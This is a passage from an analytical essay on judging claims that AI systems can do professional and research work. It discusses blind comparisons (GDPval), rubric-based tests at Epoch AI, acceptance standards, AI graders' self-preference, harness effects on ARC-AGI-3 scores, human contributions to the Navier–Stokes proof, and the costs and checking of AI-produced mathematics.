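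But using judges means accepting that they will disagree. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and four of the eight judges would have done the same. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Three of the five faculty specialists had themselves published enough to qualify as judges, so the ratings partly measured how far equally qualified people agree. Nobody could have got close to 100 percent, and 65 percent was an excellent result. A score like this means little until professionals have been graded the same way.

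### Blind comparison: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the design of the MYCIN trial to office work. It covers 44 occupations that consist mainly of digital tasks and pay the most in total wages within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US output. These occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and software developers, earn about $3 trillion a year.

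Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, about 30 per occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work the professional produced. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest. At least three people reviewed every task before it entered the set.

For the published results, experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

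When GDPval came out in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result of the seven models tested. Graders rated 47.6 percent of its work as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. Today's models are several generations newer and presumably score higher, but OpenAI no longer gives GDPval much prominence. Its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of test results but not GDPval.

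The 47.6 percent includes ties, so parity would require a rate above 50 percent. If two equally good analysts each win 40 percent of their comparisons and tie the other 20 percent, for example, each has a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. A win rate also doesn't show how consistent the work is. A system that is slightly better than the professional at half of its tasks and useless at the rest can have the same win rate as one that is always about as good, and most employers would much prefer the second.

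#### Polish

Yu and colleagues could hide who had written a prescription by putting it in a standard format, since a prescription is only a few words long. Standardising a slide presentation in this way would change the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style alone, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders who recognised AI work could have marked it down or up depending on their opinion of AI.

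Appearance also affects how graders judge the work. Claude Opus 4.1 had a better overall score than GPT-5. Claude was strongest on things like slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt, with instructions to check its pages as images before submitting, eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The prompt also included instructions to check that the work was correct, so better appearance may not explain the whole gain.

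It's reasonable for graders to care about appearance, since a client would be right to send back a report covered in black squares. But layout faults are visible at a glance, while finding a wrong formula may mean rebuilding the spreadsheet. A grader with an hour or two will probably notice nearly all the layout faults and miss some of the wrong formulas. In the report on the lock maker, a wrong formula that goes unnoticed could be far more expensive than a layout fault.

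#### Disagreement

GDPval's graders often disagreed, as MYCIN's judges had. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71 percent, while coin tosses would have averaged 50 percent.

The rate at which two graders agree gives a rough estimate of how reliable one grader is. If we ignore ties and assume that one piece of work is better and that each grader independently identifies it with probability *q*, then two graders are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Setting this to 0.71 gives *q* ≈ 0.82, so one expert picks the worse piece of work nearly one time in five. The majority verdict of three experts would be right about 92 percent of the time. Random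 mistakes like these largely cancel out in a benchmark with almost 2,000 comparisons, but not in a single-task demonstration with one expert judge. Adding graders doesn't correct a bias that they all share, such as a preference for attractive slides.

#### Rare, severe errors

A win rate counts every loss as equally bad. To see how bad GPT-5's losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of them. In about 23 percent of the ratings, the new experts disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. In about half, they rated the work "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 29 percent or so, they judged it unfit for use, including roughly 3 percent where they judged it catastrophic, meaning something like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

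GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61 percent. Three percent of those losses were catastrophic, which is at most about 1.8 percent of all its work. Paying a professional for the average task costs $361. If a company used the AI's work unchecked and saved the whole $361 every time, catastrophes in 1.8 percent of tasks would wipe out the savings once they cost more than about $20,000 each on average (361/0.018), and one bad acquisition would cost a manufacturer far more than that.

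Professionals make terrible mistakes too, and the second round of grading covered only the model's work, so these figures can't show whether the model or the professionals are more dangerous. To compare them, graders would have to rate the severity of both sides' errors across many tasks. To be 95 percent confident that catastrophes happen in fewer than 1 percent of tasks, a tester needs about 300 tasks in a row without one.

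### Parity without much economic effect

Models matched professionals on the GDPval benchmark within months of its release, but the effect on the economy was still muted. Epoch AI considered GDPval about as good as any benchmark for predicting when AI would take over people's work. It attributed the mismatch between scores and economic effect to benchmarks' bias toward tidy, easily tested tasks.

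Patwardhan and colleagues had found some evidence for this themselves. GDPval's prompts supply the full context, the system cannot ask questions, and the tasks leave out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to people. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed.

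GDPval's own cost figures suggest another reason, which would apply even if the tasks were perfectly realistic: somebody has to check the work. An expert needs 404 minutes for the average graded task. GPT-5 is about 90 times faster, so it needs about four and a half. But an expert needs another 109 minutes to review the result, and if it isn't good enough, she has to do the task herself. If the work passes her review 39 percent of the time, in line with GPT-5's win rate, the average time per task is

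4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The company therefore gets its work done 1.12 times as fast as before, not 90 times. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the average time would fall to about 316 minutes, which is only 1.28 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5 percent, using the AI took longer than working without it.

This calculation slightly underestimates the time AI saves, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts can often repair a draft instead of starting again, and they get quicker at reviewing with practice. The calculation also counts work as good enough only if it beats the professional's, though plenty of usable work would not. Even so, it shows how a system can match professionals in blind comparisons yet save their employers little time.

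The muted economic effects are weaker evidence against GDPval than they may seem, because Epoch made its criticism only four months after the paper, too soon for companies to have reorganised around a new model. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked. Even if the graders' verdicts were right, it would not follow that AI could do half of these professionals' work.

### Rubrics: the Epoch Automation Reports

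A blind comparison shows which piece of work experts prefer, but it may not show what is wrong with the other one. A rubric is better for identifying faults because it divides the assignment into separate requirements, such as "uses the latest accounts" or "states the purchase price", and a grader marks each one. Graders are also more likely to agree on whether a report states the price than on whether it is good.

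Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether AI could do its own staff's work. As Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe, six models each attempted 11 realistic tasks in October 2026. The tasks came from five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. This set-up is much more demanding than GDPval's because the model had to find what it needed.

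Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, with work that met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart so crowded with information that it failed to communicate, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In another task, Astra mistook a fault in its own pilot experiment for a finding.

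MYCIN also scored 65 percent, but its score was the share of expert verdicts in its favour. That was a strong result, because specialists averaged 55.5 percent on the same test. Fable's and Astra's scores were the share of requirements they met, and Epoch expects its employees to meet all of them.

#### Why 65 percent of the items can mean no finished tasks

Suppose work must meet all ten items on a rubric, and a system meets each item 65 percent of the time. How often the system produces acceptable work depends on how often it fails several items in the same piece of work.

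Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one. If meeting one requirement doesn't affect the chance of meeting another, the probability of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3 percent. If the system meets every requirement when it understands the assignment and none when it misunderstands it, the probability is 65 percent. The average score is 65 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show how often a system finishes a task.

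The items in real rubrics are partly linked. If the items in each of Epoch's tasks had always been met or missed together, a system that met 65 percent of them would have finished about seven of the 11 tasks. None of the work was acceptable, so the typical piece must have been partly right and partly wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly things could change. The table assumes ten independent items.

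| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a system's accuracy on each item rose from 65 to 80 percent, nine tasks out of ten would still need a person's attention, even though the gain would look large on a leaderboard. A rise from 90 to 99 percent would look smaller but would turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Hong and colleagues expect a similar shift to happen task by task, with people handing over each task as AI crosses the threshold.

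That had already happened with one task, making basic charts. Epoch dropped it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Dropping it made sense for a test meant to track what AI can't yet do. But if a tester removes each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI fails will remain, and "no model met the standard" will be true in every report until the tasks run out. A measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would need to include the charts.

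A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others on real Epoch tasks, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so even the models that did best across standard benchmarks could not be left to do this work alone. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and an employer with simpler needs might have accepted more of the models' work.

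#### What rubrics miss

Rubric scores have the same weighting problem as lists of duties. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have earned their points on the easier items, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

Rubrics also tend to favour long answers. An extra page may satisfy another requirement and will rarely cause the report to fail one. Fable 5.2's 182-page entrepreneurship paper might have done very well on a list of points to cover. Some testers correct for length, as OpenAI does in its scores for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. A tester can also add an item such as "no longer than the chief executive will read", but grading that item requires the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed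 to reduce.

Finally, whoever writes the rubric has to foresee what could go wrong. Nobody would think to include "does not invent a phone number" until an agent had invented one. A report on the lock maker that meets all twenty requirements scores 100 percent even if it contains a fabricated lawsuit. A good rubric therefore lets the grader fail work outright for a serious error that isn't on the list.

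### The acceptance standard

Under the acceptance standard, work passes only if an employer or client would use it without sending it back. Epoch used this standard when it judged that all the work in October needed rejecting or revising. The standard's advantage is that a single serious fault fails the work, however good the rest is. It also fits OpenAI's charter better than a win rate does, because the charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

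The Remote Labor Index similarly tests AI agents on freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the index was released, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent (The Decoder gives 16.1), ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3.

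The index is supposed to measure whether a paying client would accept the work, but evaluators pass it only if it is at least as good as the professional's. A client who pays a tenth of the price may accept a somewhat worse video, so the index may understate how much AI work clients would take. Its pass mark is nearly the same as GDPval's, yet the best model scored 47.6 percent on GDPval when the best agent on the index scored 2.5 percent. The gap must therefore come mostly from the projects, and perhaps the evaluators, with very little from the pass mark.

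Acceptance depends on what the client can see, so it works well for a web app, which the client can try out at once, but badly for advice such as the report on the lock maker. An expert who has time to check the evidence is a better judge of advice than the client.

It's also easy to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. Managers often send back employees' first drafts. Anson Ho, who tested AI on three of his own tasks, wrote in Epoch AI's February essay that he usually gets lots of helpful comments on his articles. If managers send back half of their analysts' first drafts, an AI whose drafts they send back half the time is working at the analysts' level. The tester should therefore measure how often reviewers send back human drafts when they don't know whose draft they are reading.

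A pass/fail verdict also puts a report that needs one corrected date in the same category as one that needs rewriting. Using the earlier GDPval figures, suppose an AI's work never passes but an expert can always fix it in 30 minutes. The work then takes 4.5 + 109 + 30 = 143.5 minutes instead of 404, which is 2.8 times as fast. Such a system would be valuable without being autonomous. A tester can account for this by recording how long the repairs took and what kind of expertise they required.

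### AI models as graders

Expert grading is slow. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for one model, at more than an hour each, take about a year of full-time work. To save money, Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

Graders choosing at random would agree half of the time. The experts were 21 percentage points above that level and the automated grader was 16 points above it, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the agreement that experts achieve beyond chance. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because the grader could not use the internet, could run only one programming language, and had trouble with sounds other than speech. They still recommend human experts for grading.

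The grader agreed less with the experts when it graded the strong OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that language models often favour their own writing. This matters whenever a company's model grades both its own successors and their competitors. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade Claude models on HealthBench Professional, and those models then appeared in a table next to Astra. That doesn't prove the comparison was unfair, but independent graders would make it more convincing.

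Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If a model fails to detect that a 182-page paper is too long, a similar model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the paper is good. The risk grows when an AI judge also helps to produce the work. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 made four attempts at each task and another copy of GPT-5 chose the best one to submit. Human experts then graded the submissions, which provided an independent check. If GPT-5 had graded them too, a higher score might only have meant that the system had become better at producing work that GPT-5 rates highly.

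An AI grader can still be useful for work that is easy to check, or for cheaply comparing many versions of a system between rounds of human grading. Before relying on it, a tester should have experts regrade a random sample and report how closely their grades match the AI's, separately for each company's models. The tester can also plant serious errors, such as an invented lawsuit in an otherwise excellent report, and count how many the grader detects.

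## Establishing who did the work and under what conditions

Grading a piece of work does not show how much of it the AI system did. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that most evidence of AI solving open problems had not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists his complaints: people announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which every model attempts under the same conditions. Most demonstrations have no such protocol, so readers have to find out the conditions for themselves.

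### Which system did it

In September 2026, within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks about AGI, OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It shows that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth external force, can speed up without limit in a finite time. The Navier–Stokes problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

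According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came from an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. The internal model was still in training, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version partway through. Astra's contribution was to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it, which took 17 hours. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build, but as the AGI Society points out, abilities that several systems have shown between them are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

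The result has held up. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) called it a major advance and began rewriting the proof to make it easier for mathematicians to follow. They finished in November with *Part II* (2026), and claim no original contribution.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the proof settles. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem allows an external force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid could break down without one. Three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. Their paper, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), studies flows like the one OpenAI constructed, and Howlett reports that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed. So the proof solves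 the prize problem as written, but the unforced problem was still open when Howlett wrote in September. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it awards the prize, and that OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

A single model name can cover several systems. The ten results that OpenAI announced in August came from an internal version of Astra, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). In its launch notes for Astra, OpenAI says that the version of the older GPT-5.6 Sol it tested differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat mode. It also says that each published score is the best across all effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Anyone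 who plans to rely on a result should therefore ask whether they can get the same version with the same settings.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test, is the clearest example of how much a harness can matter. It consists of simple turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a route to the goal. Before the launch, the ARC Prize organisation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system that solves a level with many more actions than the baseline gets a lower score.

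ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra in two harnesses. The table shows three of the six effort settings.

| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |

OpenAI had worked out the reason for such gaps in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history grew past 175,000 characters.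 When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as much output.

The same explanation fits Astra's results. In the standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned longer, presumably because it had to redo so much of its reasoning at each move. When the harness kept Astra's reasoning, the effort setting made hardly any difference.

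There is a good case for counting the whole system. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the higher score is closer to what a customer would get, and the settings were not designed for these games. Counting the whole system also arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human players could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize favors the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the models easier to compare. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

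The right score to use therefore depends on the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, so memory supplied by the harness should count, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat it as a workaround. A score achieved with a harness written for one test would be weak evidence of generality under either definition, because the harness's programmers would have done some of the work.

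The model and the harness both contributed to Astra's score, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. Sol had reached only 38.3 percent with the same two settings, and Astra also beat Sol by a wide margin in the standard harness. But OpenAI's launch page put 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph and mentioned the harness only in a footnote, which made it easy to credit the model with everything.

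ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. This makes sense because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games test only a small part of that. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true of professional work.

### How much people helped

OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, but people made important decisions. Researchers set the agents to work on the open prize problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids never break down and others to look for a disproof. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems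 and gave them the new result. They also used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges a joint effort by mathematicians and AI models. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agents produced the argument and people decided where to concentrate the effort.

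Published scales of autonomy are hard to use for this because they don't agree. In *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which has levels from L0 to L4, the top level means that AI controls the research, and few current systems come near it. Level 4 is also the highest in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), but there a person supplies the idea, outlines the plan and regularly corrects the agent's course. It is simpler to record what people contributed:

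| Level | What people contributed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A broad request. The system chose the task and did all the work | The video Claude Fable 5.2 made when Mollick asked for "the most impressive thing" |
| 1 | The task | Astra's proof of Erdős problem 126 in the benchmark |
| 2 | The task, plus feedback on a draft or a choice between drafts | The AI solution to Erdős problem 728 |
| 3 | Direction during the work, such as new targets or ideas from elsewhere | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
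| 4 | A central idea, or the repair or completion of the result | The proof that fluids without viscosity can break down under a smooth force |

Problem 728 is at level 2 because, as Tao wrote, AI solved it "more or less autonomously" but only after feedback on a first attempt. The level 4 example is by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used AI but also relied on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing.

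A work product's level is the highest that any essential step required. If the manufacturer's AI writes the whole report on the lock maker and a manager then corrects the valuation, the report is at level 4. A manager who only checks the report and approves it unchanged does not raise its level, although her time is part of the cost.

Much research that uses AI probably falls near the bottom of this table. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, but only 6 percent credited it with a substantial research contribution.

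The scale shows what kind of help people gave but not how much difference it made, and one well-chosen remark can help more than a week of supervision. The best check is to run the system again without the help, though few people have the resources to do that for a project as large as Navier–Stokes.

People can also contribute without speaking to the system. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and had put their drafts into Codex. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Buckmaster said that OpenAI started its project only after receiving information about their work, but added that he was not making an accusation. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public. The company thinks it unlikely that its models learned anything from the pair's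 sessions with its products, once names had been stripped from the data, but it does not exclude the possibility. Outsiders can't settle this from a record of the run, because the record does not show what the model was trained on.

### Whether the answer already existed

The October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems grew out of the discovery that ChatGPT was useful for searching the literature. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was testing it for this purpose when it found a paper that answered one of the problems. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then looked for more such papers. Their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions.

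eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke's post about the search said the problems were "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, called them "previously unsolved" in the announcement. According to The Decoder, "open" on the website where Thomas Bloom lists the problems meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The error was easy to make because a correct solution looks the same whether the system worked it out or found it elsewhere.

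It was also easy to repeat. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in January 2026 AI produced a proof of Erdős problem 397, which turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the school mathematics Olympiad. Feng, Trinh and colleagues took more care in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). They used Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, to go through 700 problems listed as open, and had experts check both the answers and the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that this work addressed 13 problems. Eight already had published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

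A new solution to an old problem isn't necessarily a great achievement either, since a problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody tried it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that many of the easier problems never received serious attention.

AI has since solved problems that many people had attempted. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had objected to Weil's post, now considers this result and AI's solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 183 a watershed. He and Adamczewski note that all three problems were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. Physics World describes another Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. They had used probability theory, as Erdős did,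 but the AI solved it a different way in less than a page. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's ten results followed in August and Navier–Stokes in September.

A tester can check whether an answer already existed by having a specialist search the literature, including older papers that use different terms. Adamczewski and Bloom reduced the risk that the AI would find an existing answer by choosing problems with no known solution, cutting off internet access and supplying only an offline collection of papers dated up to 2022. For the report on the lock maker, the tester would check whether a bank published a valuation when the company was for sale three years ago. If the AI found the bank's valuation, it saved the analyst some time but didn't value the company itself.

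### What an accepted result costs

The cost of a successful attempt can be very misleading because it leaves out the failed attempts. In Epoch AI's first run of the Erdős benchmark, each of five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. Astra's successful attempts cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Its 68 attempts cost about $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per solution, more than 40 times the average cost of a successful attempt.

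Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. In all, Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. But it solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for $271 or less each time, and problem 126 in all four. It made two to five attempts at most of the other problems and never succeeded. Much of the $220,000 was spent because Epoch didn't know in advance which problems suited Astra. A customer who did know could have got solutions for a few hundred dollars.

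Human checking added almost nothing to these costs because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean. Writing in Lean can make the AI's task much harder. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Experts have to read proofs written in ordinary language, including the wrong ones. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia offered solutions to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and found that 137 were wrong and only 13 correctly answered the intended question. Five of the 13 were new, so the experts had to examine about 42 proposed solutions for each new one.

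The Navier–Stokes project was much larger. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, but as many as 10,000 of them ran at once, so their combined running time could have been as much as 100 years. They produced about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI has not published a price for the internal model, but at Astra's public rate of $50 per million output tokens, these would cost $6.5 million. The whole project, including the prize problems that the agents failed to solve, produced about 300 billion tokens, which would cost $15 million at the same rate.

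The same accounting works for ordinary reports. The cost per accepted product is the cost of all the attempts, including preparation, checking and repairs, divided by the number of products accepted. The figures in this example are invented. An analyst in the manufacturer's research department needs about 6 hours and 40 minutes for a company report, which costs $400 at $60 an hour. Suppose the department asks an AI for ten reports and accepts seven without repairs, matching the 70 percent success rate assumed earlier.

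| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running the AI, 10 × $20 | $200 |
| Preparing files and instructions, 10 × 30 minutes | $300 |
| Checking the reports, 10 × 2 hours | $1,200 |
| Total | $1,700 |
| Cost per accepted report, $1,700 ÷ 7 | $243 |

The AI costs only $20 per run, but checking raises the cost of an accepted report to $243, which is still much cheaper than the analyst. If the company also needs the three rejected reports and has the analyst write them, all ten cost $2,900, or $290 each. With a success rate of 20 percent, an accepted report would cost $850, more than twice what the analyst costs. The AI and the analyst cost the same per accepted report at a success rate of 42.5 percent.

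These figures assume that the checker catches every serious error. As with GDPval, a few very expensive mistakes could wipe out the savings.

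## Judging research: whether it is right, new and worth doing

The cost of an accepted report depends on a checker who catches every serious error, and such checkers are hard to find for research. A client can open an app and see whether it runs, but a research result should be new, so there is often no known answer to compare it with. Very few people may understand the work well enough to check it. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, recalls asking a mathematician in an obscure specialty how many people in the world could understand her work, and she guessed 20 or 30.

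A judge has to assess separately whether research is right, new and worth doing, because it can be the first two without the third. For example, if an AI calculated the average sentence length in every lock maker's annual report, the result could be correct and would probably be new, but nobody would need it.

### Whether it is right

A computer can check some results in minutes, while others take a laboratory a year. The table starts with the cheapest.

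| Kind of result | How to check it | What can still be wrong after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker, and have an expert compare the formal statement with the original problem | Very little, if the expert was careful |
| Calculation with a known answer | Compare the final number with an expert's | Both may rest on the same mistaken assumption |
| Data analysis or computer experiment | Rerun the code on the same data, read the logs, and change the settings | The design of the study |
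| Laboratory result | Repeat the experiment in another laboratory | The explanation of the result |
| Interpretation | Look for evidence that separates it from rival explanations | Almost anything, since experts can disagree for decades |

#### Machine-checked proofs

Lean checks every step of a proof, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, a mathematician can say that there are infinitely many primes by writing that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If the person translating this into Lean forgets "larger than *n*", the statement says only that for every number there is a prime. Lean will accept a proof that gives the prime 7 for every number. So an expert has to check the formal statement, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

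On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. It said it had fully solved 63 percent of the problems, and 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

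Some results still need much more checking than others. One paper in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, which controls how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a large part of the region where they might have been. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. That leaves little room for a mistake, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Another paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so anyone who wants to rely on it has three papers to check.

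Checking can now be very fast. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. He and Claude posted a Lean proof, which passed its check in under 48 hours, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page. But most mathematics isn't ready to be checked this way. Left to Solve, a website where people can set AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 (about 3 percent) are stated in Lean.

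#### Calculations with a known answer

The best recent test of calculation is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 problems from current physics research, on subjects from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The researchers asked specialists for problems whose answers were impossible to guess and, as far as anyone knew, not publicly available. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. Where the answer was a formula, the researchers supplied values to put into it so that they could grade every agent on a number.

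One problem is to calculate the Page time, a milestone in how a black hole releases information, in a four-dimensional model. A 2020 paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically without being misled at the points where they are ill-behaved. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker systems in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

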